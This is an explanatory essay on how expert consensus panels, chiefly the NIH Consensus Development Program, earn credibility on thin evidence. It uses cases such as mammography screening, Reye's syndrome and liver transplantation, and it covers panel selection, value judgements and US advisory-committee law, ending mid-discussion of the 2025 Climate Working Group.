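# How expert consensus panels earn credibility when the evidence is thin

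## What a consensus panel is and why anyone should trust one

An expert consensus panel is a temporary group of people with no stake in the dispute they are asked to judge. They hear evidence on set questions in public, deliberate in private and publish one agreed written judgement. The best-documented panels were run by the Consensus Development Program at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal government's main medical research agency. They issued more than 160 statements between 1977 and 2013, when NIH retired the programme, according to NIH's *Consensus Development Program*. Many other countries set up programmes on the same model.

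Consensus panels exist because people often have to act on technical questions that they cannot judge for themselves. In 1977, for example, a healthy American woman of 45 might have wondered whether to have a yearly mammogram. The X-ray might find a cancer early, but the radiation might eventually cause one. She could not assess the studies, and even a specialist would not have found an answer in them. According to NIH's account of the first conference (NIH, 1977), one randomised trial had tested screening. It had so far shown no benefit for women under 50, and mammography had improved a good deal since the trial began. The evidence was thin, meaning that it was too sparse, indirect or conflicting to settle the question without judgement, so she needed someone else's judgement and a reason to rely on it.

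### Credibility, accuracy and influence

A judgement is credible when an outsider has good reason to rely on it, accurate when it is true, and influential when people act on it. People often confuse these properties, but a judgement can easily have one without the others.

Accuracy, influence and credibility can each occur without the other two. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a passer-by who utters a sophisticated mathematical proposition. If the speaker is a nine-year-old child, the hearer has no good reason to believe it. If the proposition is true but the hearer ignores it, the child is accurate but has neither credibility nor influence. Goldman also describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The guru has influence, but his teachings need not be true, and nobody outside the circle has a reason to accept them. Finally, suppose a well-trained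 doctor with no money at stake reads all the existing trials and advises against an operation. If the patient has it anyway and a later trial shows that it works, the doctor was credible but neither accurate nor influential.

In practice, a doctor can have decent grounds for a false belief. In a review of the philosopher Miriam Solomon's book *Making Medical Knowledge*, the physician Joseph Fins (2016) recalls learning as a junior hospital doctor that the drug digitalis could restore a normal heartbeat in atrial fibrillation. Trainees used it regularly. Their teachers believed it worked, there was a physiological account of why it should, and patients sometimes recovered after a dose. But some episodes end by themselves, and trials later showed that digitalis did no better than placebo.

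On the day a panel publishes, nobody can yet measure its accuracy or influence, so readers have only its credibility to judge it by.

### How a layperson can judge experts

Goldman asks whether a novice can justifiably prefer one of two rival experts while remaining a novice. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments the two experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two experts' expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their past record.

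Experts' arguments help a novice less than one would hope. Many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true, and he is also badly placed to judge how far they support the conclusion. He can still observe how the experts respond to each other. If one rebuts every point and the other never answers, that is some sign of who knows more, though a fallible one, since a well-coached witness also sounds fluent. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, offers a cruder and probably safer test, which is to watch for people who repeat a claim after an opponent has refuted it, without addressing the refutation. Her example is a denier of evolution who asserts that there are no transitional fossils, hears a palaeontologist go through the fossil ancestors of the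 whale one by one, and then repeats the assertion.

Either test requires the rivals to meet, but most laypeople never see that happen. They hear each side's case separately and second-hand. In a panel's public session, experts present and take questions, so the rivals meet in one room in front of people who have read the literature.

Counting heads is more treacherous, and Goldman shows why with a little probability. Let H be the disputed claim, X the event that one expert believes it, and Y the event that a second expert does. The first expert's belief should shift a novice's odds on H by the ratio

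P(X | H) / P(X | not-H).

Learning that the second expert agrees multiplies those odds again, by

P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H).

A blind follower agrees with the first expert whether H is true or false, so both terms of the second ratio are 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is still 1 if he agrees only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false. In an invented example, an expert believes H with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. His belief doubles the odds of H, raising its probability from 50% to 67%. Adding a hundred blind followers leaves it at 67%, but a second, equally reliable expert who reaches the same belief independently raises it to 80%.

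Sixteen people who sign a panel's statement have not judged the evidence independently, because they read the same papers, heard the same speakers and wrote the text together. Goldman allows that one person's agreement with another can still count if that person listens to the other's reasons, looks for objections the other missed, and concurs only after finding that those objections fail. When panel members work this way, their agreement adds some credibility to the statement. But they draft it in executive session, the closed meeting in which the panel deliberates, so readers cannot see whether they did.

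Interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. A layperson can find out who pays whom without knowing any oncology. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to spot, and endorsements from more people in that field don't help.

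Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence of expertise, because claims that only experts can assess today sometimes become plain to everyone later. Hardly anyone can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right has shown that she knows something. Consensus panels do badly by this measure, because a panel that disbands after three days has no record, and a programme that takes on questions with thin evidence may wait decades to learn whether its answers were right.

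Anderson asks laypeople to assess three things about people who make scientific claims: their expertise, their honesty, and whether they answer to criticism from others who know the subject. She then asks laypeople to check whether the trustworthy experts agree, and advises suspending judgement until they do. That is sound advice for someone forming an opinion, but it doesn't much help the woman with the mammogram appointment, because doing nothing is also a choice.

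Her criteria fit a consensus panel awkwardly in two more ways. She ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and finally the leaders of the field in question. NIH came to prefer panellists who had published no position on the topic, so the field's leaders tend to address the panel while people she ranks lower judge the evidence. She also counts consensus statements by a field's leaders as evidence that the field agrees. A panel that meets because the field is divided cannot supply that kind of evidence, since its members can agree on a text while the researchers still disagree.

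*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman and his successors, questions whether assessing rival experts will reliably take a layperson from doubt to a better justified judgement. A panel eases the difficulty somewhat, because the layperson has to decide whether to trust the panel's members instead of choosing between the rival experts himself. He can check many of the relevant facts about them, including who sat on the panel, who employs them, whether the losing side got to speak, and whether anyone answered it.

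So a visible procedure can give outsiders reasons to trust a panel even if they don't understand the science. It cannot create evidence or show how well the panel reasoned in private. It can also win trust whether or not the panel's judgement deserves it. Solomon, as Fins reports, describes NIH's conferences as "epistemic rituals" that put a stamp of approval on research results.

### How the NIH programme began

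NIH grew rapidly after the Second World War. Its appropriation rose from $98 million in 1956 to $930 million in 1963, then levelled off, and by the 1970s its funders wanted to see what their money had produced. In *The National Institutes of Health Yesterday, Today, and Tomorrow*, Donald Fredrickson (1978), the agency's director at the time, acknowledged that there had to be "practical, useful results" and that this demand lay behind the phrase "consensus development".

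Accounts differ on what the worry was. Fins writes that Congress feared that advances made with federal money were not reaching patients. Sharon Baratz, in *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program*, written for the Institute of Medicine, stresses the pace of new technology, rising costs and concern about the quality of care. The programme had to address both sets of concerns by encouraging doctors to adopt good treatments sooner but to wait on costly, untested ones. It also had to avoid seeming to tell doctors how to practise, which preoccupied its administrators throughout, according to the history *Between Bench and Bedside* (2018).

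The first conference, on breast cancer screening, met in Bethesda, Maryland, from 14 to 16 September 1977. Since 1973 the National Cancer Institute and the American Cancer Society had been running demonstration projects at 29 locations that offered women regular examinations, including mammography, and critics had asked whether the X-rays might cause some breast cancers. NIH picked sixteen panellists. Most were physicians or epidemiologists, but the panel also included a law professor, a city councilwoman from Richmond, Virginia, and a Catholic sister from Yale's divinity school. None had a known public position on mass screening or had played a significant part in the projects, and none worked for the federal government or the American Cancer Society. NIH sent 280 letters inviting statements, and attendance averaged about 350 a session. The panel deliberated in public, unlike later panels.

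The panel's answers followed the one trial closely. It concluded that screening could cut breast cancer deaths by about 40% in women over 50, so the projects should keep screening the women of that age already enrolled. It found no convincing case for routine mammography in women under 50. In that group, it would have limited mammography to women in their forties who had had breast cancer or whose mother or sister had, and to women under 40 who had had it themselves. On ethical grounds, however, it allowed younger women already in the projects to continue if they wished, provided they were told that the benefit was unproven and that there was a presumed risk. NIH's account records that the panel could not agree on whether a randomised trial in younger women was feasible. When Fredrickson summarised the result a year later, he reduced it to a rule that routine mammography was for women of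 50 and over. He called the conference a success and promised more.

In October 1978 NIH set up a coordinating office, the Office of Medical Applications of Research, to run the series.

The consensus panel has several origins, including the science court, which the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in 1967. In *Elitism vs. Checks and Balances in Communicating Scientific Information to the Public*, Kantrowitz (1993) looks back on his efforts to get it a major public test. Scientists on opposite sides of a policy dispute would argue their factual claims and face something like cross-examination. *Proposed Science Court*, a defence of the scheme, adds that any finding would stand only until new evidence arose, and that the court would report what is known and what is not. Questions of value would be left to a separate, later stage.

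The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk rejects that division. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she argues that people cannot debate the science apart from how they mean to use it, and she also finds Kantrowitz's version fairly elitist. NIH asked for consensus, whereas Kantrowitz had wanted an unbiased decision, but it kept much of his split between facts and values. Under the coordinating office's rules, the outcome of a conference should not depend mainly on the panellists' value judgements. The mammography case suggests that Pamuk has a point, because a trial cannot measure how much benefit would justify irradiating a healthy woman.

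The National Academies' *Consensus Development at the NIH* names three other models for the consensus panel. The courts contributed judges or jurors without a stake who hear and weigh evidence. The scientific meeting contributed researchers presenting work to their peers, and the town meeting contributed the right of anyone interested to speak.

### The timetable

By about 1990 the process had settled into a routine, which Baratz describes. Planning normally took 12 to 15 months, though NIH at least once did it in five.

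| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 to 15 months before | NIH staff settle the topic and choose a chair. A planning committee, which includes the chair, drafts four to six questions and proposes speakers and panellists. |
| Several months before | The chair gives each question to a subgroup of the panel, which outlines an answer. |
| About 3 months before | Panellists receive a literature search. |
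| At least 1 month before | Panellists receive abstracts of the talks. |
| The day before | The panel meets, collects the outlines and sketches the statement. |
| Day 1, morning | The head of the coordinating office delivers the charge to the panel, and the public session opens. |
| Day 1, until evening | Speakers take 15 to 30 minutes each. Every hour of talks brings about half an hour of discussion: the panel asks questions, then the audience and the other speakers. |
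| Day 1, after the talks | The panel withdraws to draft. |
| Day 2, first half | The remaining speakers testify. |
| Day 2, afternoon and night | The panel drafts in executive session until it reaches consensus, sometimes into the early morning. |
| Day 3, morning | The chair reads the draft aloud, and the audience comments. The panel withdraws again to decide on changes. |
| Day 3, afternoon | The panel meets the press. |
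| The next 2 weeks | Panellists may send in further changes, which are mostly matters of style. |

The outline barely changed in later years. According to NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program*, panels had 12 to 16 members, who received travel expenses but no fee, and heard about 21 speakers. Three of the speakers presented a systematic review, which the panel had received about six weeks earlier. Such a review finds and appraises all the relevant studies by rules fixed in advance. The draft went online on the third day, and the final text followed about six weeks later, with corrections but no change to the findings.

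The schedule is tight. At twenty minutes each, 21 talks take seven hours, and discussion at the older rate adds another three and a half. The panel then has an afternoon and a night to agree on a text. The next morning it reads the text aloud to an audience that Baratz puts at anywhere from 200 to 1,100, including the people whose work it has just judged.

An ordinary conference cost about $116,000 at the end of the 1980s. Conferences that the coordinating office ran with the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development cost about $275,000. In these joint conferences, unlike the ordinary ones, the panel first met 12 to 18 months ahead, drafted a report on the literature and sent it to interested organisations and individuals, so people had time to find faults in the draft before the public session.

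## Choosing a question the evidence can bear

Planning for an NIH conference began with the choice of a topic. Baratz lists the four criteria that the coordinating office used in 1988:

1. The topic matters to public health and affects a significant number of people.
2. There is a scientific controversy that a conference could clarify, or a gap between what researchers know and what doctors do that it could narrow.
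3. There is enough scientific information to answer the questions and, as far as possible, resolve the controversy.
4. The answer does not depend mainly on the panellists' impressions or value judgements.

Topics that are both controversial and backed by adequate evidence are hard to find. Doctors often argue about a treatment because the studies are few, poor or contradictory, and good trials tend to reduce the disagreement. Some topics meet both criteria, such as those where the studies are sound but most doctors haven't caught up with them. But the topics that interest Congress and the newspapers may not be among them. Baratz describes an ongoing conflict between turning away topics with too little data and giving in to pressure to hold a conference on them.

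In the National Academies' *Recommendations for Program Function*, an Institute of Medicine committee argued that conferences could be useful when evidence was thin, because a panel could tell doctors, patients and insurers that nobody had the evidence for a well-grounded recommendation. That seems right, provided the panel's questions allow that answer.

### Wording the questions

The planning committee's four to six questions usually covered efficacy, risks, clinical uses and future research. The 1988 rules required questions that the panel could answer from the data speakers presented, without relying on opinion alone. The wording also had to make it clear whether the panel had reached consensus.

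An Institute of Medicine committee warned that poorly worded questions lead to ambiguous or overly general recommendations, and it wanted people who had not drafted the questions to check them. Suppose a panel asks, "What is the role of this drug in migraine?" Sixteen panellists can sign a statement that it has an important role in selected patients while disagreeing about which patients. If the panel instead asks how many migraine days a month the drug prevents compared with placebo, the panellists have to give a number or admit that they can't agree on one.

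Wortman and Vinokur classified the 84 questions put to 12 conferences held between 1980 and 1982, an average of seven per conference, which is more than the later norm. Most concerned a technology's benefits and the right conditions for using it. Only five were economic, legal or ethical. Markle and Chubin (1987), in *Consensus Development in Biomedicine*, count three of these as economic, one as legal and one as ethical. They add that seven of the 12 panels included non-medical professionals such as lawyers and ethicists, but five of those seven never addressed a question of this kind.

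### Two labels for one process

By 2006 NIH was running two types of conference. NIH explained that year that planners chose a Consensus Development Conference when they had strong evidence and could expect the panel to give clinical direction. When the evidence was too weak for a meaningful consensus, they held a State-of-the-Science Conference, which summarised what researchers knew and recommended further studies. NIH called the process for both "completely identical".

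Kramer (2008), in *Use of EPC Evidence Reviews*, ranked evidence by study design. Randomised trials and cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, ranked high enough to support recommendations for practice. Lower-ranked evidence led to a research agenda instead. This included case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't, as well as case reports and expert opinion.

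NIH used a conference's title to tell doctors how strong the evidence was. According to an NIH handout, the agency held a Consensus Development Conference when very good evidence existed but practice had not caught up, and a State-of-the-Science Conference to warn doctors that some common practices had no good data behind them. In 2006 it held a State-of-the-Science Conference on multivitamins for preventing chronic disease, and in 2008 a Consensus Development Conference on hydroxyurea for sickle cell disease.

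This was an honest way to ease the conflict between controversy and evidence, but it had two drawbacks. The planners chose the label, so they had publicly graded the evidence before the panel heard any of it. And both types had the same kind of panel, public session and press conference, so a reader who missed the title could easily mistake one for the other. The split also reserved the word "consensus" for topics that the evidence had already mostly settled, so the State-of-the-Science statements, and the conferences NIH held before the split, are the places to see how its panels handled thin evidence.

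### Reye's syndrome: the question left out

Reye's syndrome is a rare disease of the brain and liver that affects children recovering from influenza or chickenpox. In the late 1970s it killed between a fifth and a third of the children reported to the national surveillance system. NIH held a conference on it in March 1981, after concern in Congress had made the disease a higher priority.

Four months earlier, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) had published evidence that aspirin might be involved. CDC's *Reye Syndrome* (1980) described an Ohio study in which 95 of 98 children with the syndrome (97%) had taken aspirin or another salicylate during the preceding illness, compared with 114 of 160 similar children without it (71%). After adjusting for fever and other symptoms, the investigators estimated that salicylates multiplied the risk by 11.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to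 47.5. Two smaller studies, in Michigan and Arizona, also suggested a link. CDC advised parents to be cautious but did not claim proof, since parents of a gravely ill child may remember medicines better and sicker children may receive more of them.

The conference had three questions, on diagnosis, treatment and research needs. According to the account Baratz quotes, the planners had left out aspirin because the question had no scientific answer at the time. But people in the audience reacted, some panellists were concerned, and the panel had to add a passage about it. In NIH's *The Diagnosis and Treatment of Reye's Syndrome* (1981), the panel conceded that nobody had presented the aspirin data, because its questions covered only diagnosis and treatment. It called caution with salicylates prudent for children with influenza or chickenpox, but asked for more studies before recommending any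 change in how doctors treat children's fevers. A parent could have concluded either that aspirin called for caution or that there was no need to change anything yet.

Within a year CDC had asked eight outside consultants the question that NIH's planners had avoided. The consultants also had a fourth study, in which all 12 patients had taken salicylates, compared with 12 of 29 controls. CDC's *National Surveillance for Reye Syndrome, 1981* records that they thought the studies' flaws were unlikely to fully explain the link, and that they advised avoiding salicylates where possible in children with chickenpox or presumed influenza. The Surgeon General issued a warning in June 1982, but paediatricians and industry representatives kept disputing the studies, and warning labels became compulsory only in 1986. In 1997, CDC staff judged the marked fall in cases as parents stopped giving children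 aspirin to be the most convincing confirmation of the link.

The planners were right that nobody knew whether aspirin caused the syndrome, but wrong to conclude that a panel had nothing to judge. A panel could have assessed how likely the association was to be real rather than an artefact. Case-control studies fall below Kramer's line, but a randomised trial was hardly practical. The syndrome affected about one child in 100,000 each year, so investigators would have had to follow a million children for a year to see ten cases.

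### Liver transplantation: the question nobody asked aloud

In *Liver Transplantation in Massachusetts*, Havighurst and King describe the case of Jamie Fiske, a baby dying of liver disease in 1982. Only a transplant might prolong her life, but many authorities still considered the operation experimental. This mattered because Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, did not cover experimental procedures, and other insurers were unlikely to pay for them either.

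Transplant results had recently improved. The surgeon Thomas Starzl and his team had treated 170 patients between 1963 and 1979, and 32% of them survived for a year. After he began using cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses rejection, one-year survival rose to 70% for 40 transplants done in 1980 and 1981.

Markle and Chubin interviewed the officials involved and traced how these figures led to a conference. In February 1982 Surgeon General C. Everett Koop urged his department to declare the operation no longer experimental, so that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for the poor, could pay for it in children up to age six. Lester Salans, acting director of the responsible NIH institute, thought a consensus conference premature because it would imply that the operation was ready for wide use. He proposed a "state-of-the-art" meeting instead.

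That June, NIH gave a planning group one morning to decide whether the data were adequate. If they were, NIH would hold a consensus conference, and if not, a research conference. The group, which included Starzl himself, voted unanimously for a consensus conference, reasoning that someone could update the data in time.

The panel met in June 1983 with five questions, none of them about cost, payment or fairness in choosing patients. The first was whether transplantation was "appropriate therapy" for any groups of patients. One suitable group was enough for a yes, and "appropriate" could refer to survival, suffering or value for money. Harvey Fineberg, a health policy professor at Harvard, told the panel that most of the fundamental questions about liver transplants were value judgements. He proposed a randomised trial comparing transplantation with conventional treatment on survival, quality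 of life and cost. Some panellists dismissed such trials as unethical.

In NIH's *Liver Transplantation* (1983), the panel reported that 20 to 40% of patients died within a month of surgery. The centres had supplied no control data, and the panel said it did not have enough information for a thorough assessment. It still concluded that transplantation "deserves broader application", at a limited number of centres. The panel never used the word "experimental", but others took its statement as a ruling on whether the operation was experimental. Starzl had told the panel that it was "a service, not human experimentation". In his 1989 review of the field, posted online as *Starzl Liver Transplantation pt 1* (2019), he wrote that the conference had concluded that transplantation was a service "as opposed to an experimental procedure".

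The conference did achieve something. Richard Crout, who helped run the coordinating office, told Markle and Chubin that the point was to "smoke out the surgeons" and make them show their data to their peers. Salans's state-of-the-art meeting could have done that too, with less risk of being taken for an endorsement.

### Can a panel separate facts from values?

Markle and Chubin conclude that the programme rested on a mistaken idea of science, in which experts can set their values aside and must then agree on the evidence. When a critic attacked the 1984 cholesterol conference on similar grounds, the coordinating office replied that its conferences considered only scientific issues. The liver statement makes that hard to believe, because the panel recommended surgery when, among other things, a patient's quality of life had fallen to "unacceptable levels". No trial can set that threshold,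 just as none could set one for mammography.

A panel that can't avoid value judgements can at least state them. At least six NIH conferences in the mid-1980s made some use of decision analysis, in which analysts separately estimate how likely each outcome is and how much it is worth. They then vary the assumptions to see whether the best choice changes.

Here is an invented example. Without a transplant, a patient will live six months. With one, she has a 30% chance of dying at once and a 70% chance of living another 24 months, so she can expect 0.7 × 24 = 16.8 months on average. Let *w* be the worth to her of a month after surgery, compared with a month without it. The transplant is the better choice if

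16.8*w* > 6, or *w* > 0.36.

A panel can take the 70% and the 24 months from data, publish the threshold of 0.36, and leave *w* to the patient. Even this contains a value judgement, because it assumes she cares only about the average. If her daughter is getting married next month, she might reasonably refuse the operation whatever *w* is.

Panels varied in how much they used these models, and one NIH coordinator told Baratz that the analysis had added nothing to the process. A panel can also state its values in ordinary prose, including how much proof it considers enough. With Reye's syndrome, a needless warning would have made families change their fever medicine, but children could have died if a needed warning wasn't given. That difference is a good reason to warn on weaker evidence.

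The Institute of Medicine's committee went further in the National Academies' *Recommendations for Program Structure*, urging NIH to make sure that someone addressed the economic, social and ethical issues openly, if necessary a second panel. Groups can sometimes agree on such matters. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, describes 33 physicians, bioethicists and medical economists from ten countries who met in Wisconsin in 1988 to write guidelines on stopping medical treatment. The whole group endorsed the guidelines, apart from minority dissents on two details. However, people willing to travel to write such guidelines may have thought alike to begin with.

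Markle and Chubin also complained that officials and surgeons had largely determined the outcome before the liver conference opened. Stating values does not address this problem. The remedy is to let outsiders see and challenge the questions while there is still time to change them.

### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose the planners of the Reye's conference had accepted the aspirin question as a worried parent might put it: "Is aspirin safe for children with a viral illness?" The panel could have answered "generally, yes" without anyone knowing how much risk its members had in mind. The studies that CDC had already published would have supported three better questions:

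1. Did children with Reye's syndrome take salicylates during the preceding illness more often than similar children who did not develop it, and by how much?
2. Could parents' memories or the severity of the illness explain the whole difference?
3. If salicylates do cause the syndrome, what share of cases would disappear if children with these illnesses stopped taking them?

The answer to the first question is yes, by 97% to 71% in Ohio. The second question takes judgement, but the panel would have had data to work with. If parents of sick children remembered more medicines, they should also have reported more acetaminophen, the main alternative to aspirin. In Ohio they reported less, 16% against 32%. Panellists could have voted "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", and readers would have seen whether the panel agreed.

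The third needs only arithmetic. The share of cases that would disappear is the proportion of patients who took salicylates, multiplied by (*R* − 1)/*R*, where *R* is the relative risk. With the Ohio figures, that is

0.97 × (11.3 − 1)/11.3 ≈ 0.88,

or 88% of cases. The ends of the confidence interval give 61% and 95%, so even the low estimate would mean preventing most cases.

The panel would still have had to decide whether to warn parents. It could have written that it advised against aspirin because changing medicines unnecessarily would do a child little harm, while missing a real cause could be fatal. Critics would then have known which judgment to challenge. In 1976 the Food and Drug Administration had voiced suspicions about acetaminophen too, so the panel would also have had to say how sure it was that the substitute was safer.

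## Choosing the panel

The planning committee that drafted a conference's questions also nominated the people who would answer them. According to Baratz, NIH's coordinating office assembled two types of panel. A balanced panel seats equal numbers of advocates for the opposing positions. A neutral panel consists of experts who have published no opinion on the topic. The theory is that people who haven't committed themselves in print find it easier to follow the evidence.

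### Neutral or balanced

To recruit a balanced panel, planners must identify the sides and find equally able advocates for each. This is manageable when surgeons and physicians disagree about one operation, but much harder when there are four positions or when one position has only a few supporters. To recruit a neutral panel, planners search the literature and exclude anyone who has taken a position.

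By the late 1980s NIH was using neutral panels. Jacoby, a former officer of the coordinating office, had reported that discussions in balanced panels tended to "degenerate into unconstructive debate". This is one insider's account, and nobody seems to have compared the statements the two types of panel produced. But the account is plausible, because someone who has defended a treatment for ten years has a reputation to protect, and an NIH panel had only an afternoon and a night to agree on its text. With equal numbers, neither side can outvote the other, so members may settle for wording vague enough to suit both.

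One advantage of balanced panels is that when known opponents sign the same statement, their agreement gives outsiders strong evidence, because some of the opponents had good reason to refuse. Suppose a drug's leading critic would endorse it with probability 0.5 if it works and 0.05 if it doesn't. Her signature multiplies the odds that it works by ten, raising the probability from 50% to 91%. If a neutral panellist's signature only doubles the odds, it raises the probability to 67%. But the critic refuses half the time even when the drug works, and the panel may then have nothing to publish.

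Choosing a neutral panel means giving up expertise. People who have studied a treatment for years have nearly always published on it, so a neutral panel excludes most of them. Its members learn the subject from papers NIH sends them and a day and a half of talks, many given by the advocates the planners kept off the panel. The panelists may not know which trials had trouble keeping their patients or which results other laboratories could not repeat. The problem is worst in young fields such as AI, where many of the people who know the most work for the companies whose products a panel would judge.

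It may also reduce the panel's authority. Asch and Lowe, whom Baratz cites, wanted panels of experts who represented their professions, because the members' standing would validate the recommendations. A cardiologist who dislikes a statement can easily dismiss it if no prominent cardiologist signed it.

### Vetting the candidates

NIH's vetting began with that literature search, which covered every candidate, including the chair. The coordinating office excluded federal employees to avoid the appearance of undue federal influence, and wanted panellists who lived in the United States. It also looked for people who could weigh evidence, work with others, and had no vested interest in the technology.

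From the people who passed, the planners tried to assemble a mixture:

- researchers who worked in the field
- health professionals who used the technology
- methodologists, such as epidemiologists and biostatisticians, who could judge how well investigators had designed and analysed their studies
- public representatives, who might be ethicists, lawyers, theologians, economists, consumers or patients

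These requirements conflict. Most researchers in the field have published a position on the topic, and health professionals who use a technology may also earn their living from it. A surgeon who performs 200 operations a year and publishes nothing would pass the literature search, even though a verdict against the operation would cost him much of his income. The search also misses opinions that people hold but don't publish. Oliver, a critic of the 1984 cholesterol conference, complained that the panel was biased against cholesterol.

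NIH's later rules dealt with part of this problem. Its *FAQs* described a "court model" in which panellists, like jurors, had no financial or career interest in the topic. They were highly regarded in their own fields but not closely aligned with the subject. NIH also refused contributions from anyone outside government. The stricter test for panellists would exclude the busy surgeon, and the panel would lose his knowledge of how the operation goes in an ordinary hospital.

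### Keeping planners, speakers and judges apart

Jacoby proposed a "separation of powers" among those who plan a conference, those who speak at it and those who judge. He thought dividing these jobs would help keep the participants impartial and their influence equal.

NIH adopted part of the idea. By the end of the 1980s, planners could not serve as ordinary panellists, and the coordinating office discouraged them from speaking. But the chair sat on the planning committee and then led the panel. A coordinator from the sponsoring NIH institute also took part in nearly every stage, chairing the planning meeting, setting the criteria for the panel's literature search, and attending the executive session to check facts and keep the panel within the office's guidelines.

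A sponsor that picks the planners, speakers and panellists can steer the result without telling anyone what to write. It can leave out an awkward question, invite the more persuasive speakers from one side, and choose panellists whose training inclines them to agree. Each choice may look reasonable by itself. Suppose that, as a result of these choices, the panel will endorse a treatment with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.85 if it doesn't. Goldman's ratio is then 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, so even if the panellists are sincere, their endorsement raises the probability that the treatment works only from 50% to about 51%.

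The liver transplant conference had a milder version of this problem, because the surgeon Thomas Starzl helped decide to hold it and then spoke to the panel.

In the programme's later years, NIH kept the sponsoring institutes away from the panel throughout the process. NIH also pointed out that the office running the programme awarded no grants or contracts on the topics. But a topic could go ahead only if an NIH institute, centre or office agreed to co-sponsor the conference and help plan it, so sponsors still helped to decide which topics the panels considered.

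### A narrow circle

Wortman and colleagues reported in 1988 that participants came from a fairly narrow segment of the biomedical community and that panellists and speakers were often acquaintances of NIH staff. Few participants took part in more than one conference. But staff who recruit from their own contacts will mostly find medical researchers, and Baratz notes that they may know fewer people in policy and the social sciences.

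Henig recorded a more serious charge, that panels were "stacked in favor of the clinical status quo or NIH-supported recommendations". This is harder to assess because a careful panel will often decline to recommend a change when evidence is thin, whoever sits on it. A cautious statement is therefore poor evidence of stacking. A better sign of stacking would be if panels demanded stronger evidence for treatments that NIH had not supported than for those it had.

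Seymour Perry, who had directed the coordinating office, recommended a broader and more systematic search for participants. In 1990 the Institute of Medicine's committee turned this into a set of proposals in its report for the National Academies. It wanted NIH to ask a wide range of organisations and individuals to suggest speakers and panellists. It also wanted the planning committee to have a chair from outside NIH and to include nurses, insurers, economists, ethicists and patients where relevant. Finally, it proposed an outside advisory council to oversee the whole programme and help choose its topics.

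The committee also advised choosing panellists whose expertise overlapped. If a panel has only one statistician, the other members may ignore her or have to accept whatever she says about the trials. If a second member can follow the analysis, the others can hear the two of them debate it. Choosing members who each know more than one field provides this overlap without enlarging the panel.

The committee split over whether the panel's chair should also help plan the conference. Most members thought that planning it would help the chair understand it better, and that this outweighed the risk of giving one person too much control. Others disagreed, and several suggested that NIH try keeping the chair off the planning committee or bringing in a professional facilitator. The doubters seem right when the topic is bitterly disputed. NIH could brief a chair on the plans in writing, but it could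 not easily persuade the losing side that someone who had helped frame the questions was open to every answer.

### How membership changes the verdict

The clearest way to find out how much membership matters is to give the same evidence to panels with different members. In medical comparisons of this kind, specialists who perform a procedure have tended to rate it more favourably than mixed panels do. This does not show which group is right, since the specialists may know from experience which patients benefit, or they may overlook the harm after spending their careers performing the procedure.

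Replacing one panellist can change a panel's rating substantially. For example, nine panellists might rate an operation from 1 (never appropriate) to 9 (always appropriate), with every surgeon giving it 8 and everyone else giving it 4. With five surgeons, the median rating is 8. If the planners replace one surgeon with a general practitioner, the median falls to 4, although the evidence is the same and nobody has changed their mind. The mean falls only from 6.2 to 5.8. Real panellists talk to one another and may converge, so the effect will rarely be this large. Still, readers who see only the final rating cannot tell whether it reflects the evidence or the choice of one panellist.

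Publishing each member's rating alongside their specialty would help. If surgeons and non-surgeons gave similar ratings, readers could stop worrying about how many surgeons were on the panel. If the groups disagreed, readers would learn more from the split than from the median.

### What US law requires

Choosing members becomes a legal matter when a group advises the US government. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to prevent secret or biased outside influence on federal decisions while giving agencies an open way to use outside expertise, according to The Wildlife Society's *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump’s climate agenda*. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Plaintiffs’ Brief on Remedies* (2026), written for a lawsuit under the act, sets out what an agency must do under the act and its regulations:

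1. Consult the General Services Administration, the agency that oversees such committees, and formally record that the committee is in the public interest. The agency must also explain why its own staff, an existing committee or a public hearing could not do the job.
2. Announce the committee in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and file a charter.
3. Write a plan that states which points of view the committee needs, and advertise widely enough to reach people who hold them.
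4. Appoint members who are "fairly balanced" in their points of view and suited to the committee's task, and prevent the agency or any special interest from exerting inappropriate influence over their advice.
5. Give notice of meetings, open them to the public and make the records available.

An agency can satisfy these rules with a committee of strong advocates, provided the mixture is fair. But the rules do not specify how many seats each view deserves. If nineteen researchers in twenty agree, an evenly split committee will make the field look divided. If the agency appoints members in proportion, there may be only one dissenter, and on a committee of ten there may be none. Because reasonable people can disagree about which arrangement is fair, fairness is harder to check than whether an agency announced a meeting.

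### The Climate Working Group

This law had an unusually clear test in 2025, when US Energy Secretary Chris Wright hand-picked five researchers for a Climate Working Group: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. All five question prevailing climate science, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The lawsuit that followed alleged that Wright wanted them to provide "balance" against the consensus of climate scientists, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*.

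The act requires balance within each committee, where members with opposing views can challenge a draft before the government uses it. Wright's supporters could say that a report by sceptics would balance the earlier assessments, most of which mainstream scientists had written, but that is a different idea of balance from the one in the act.

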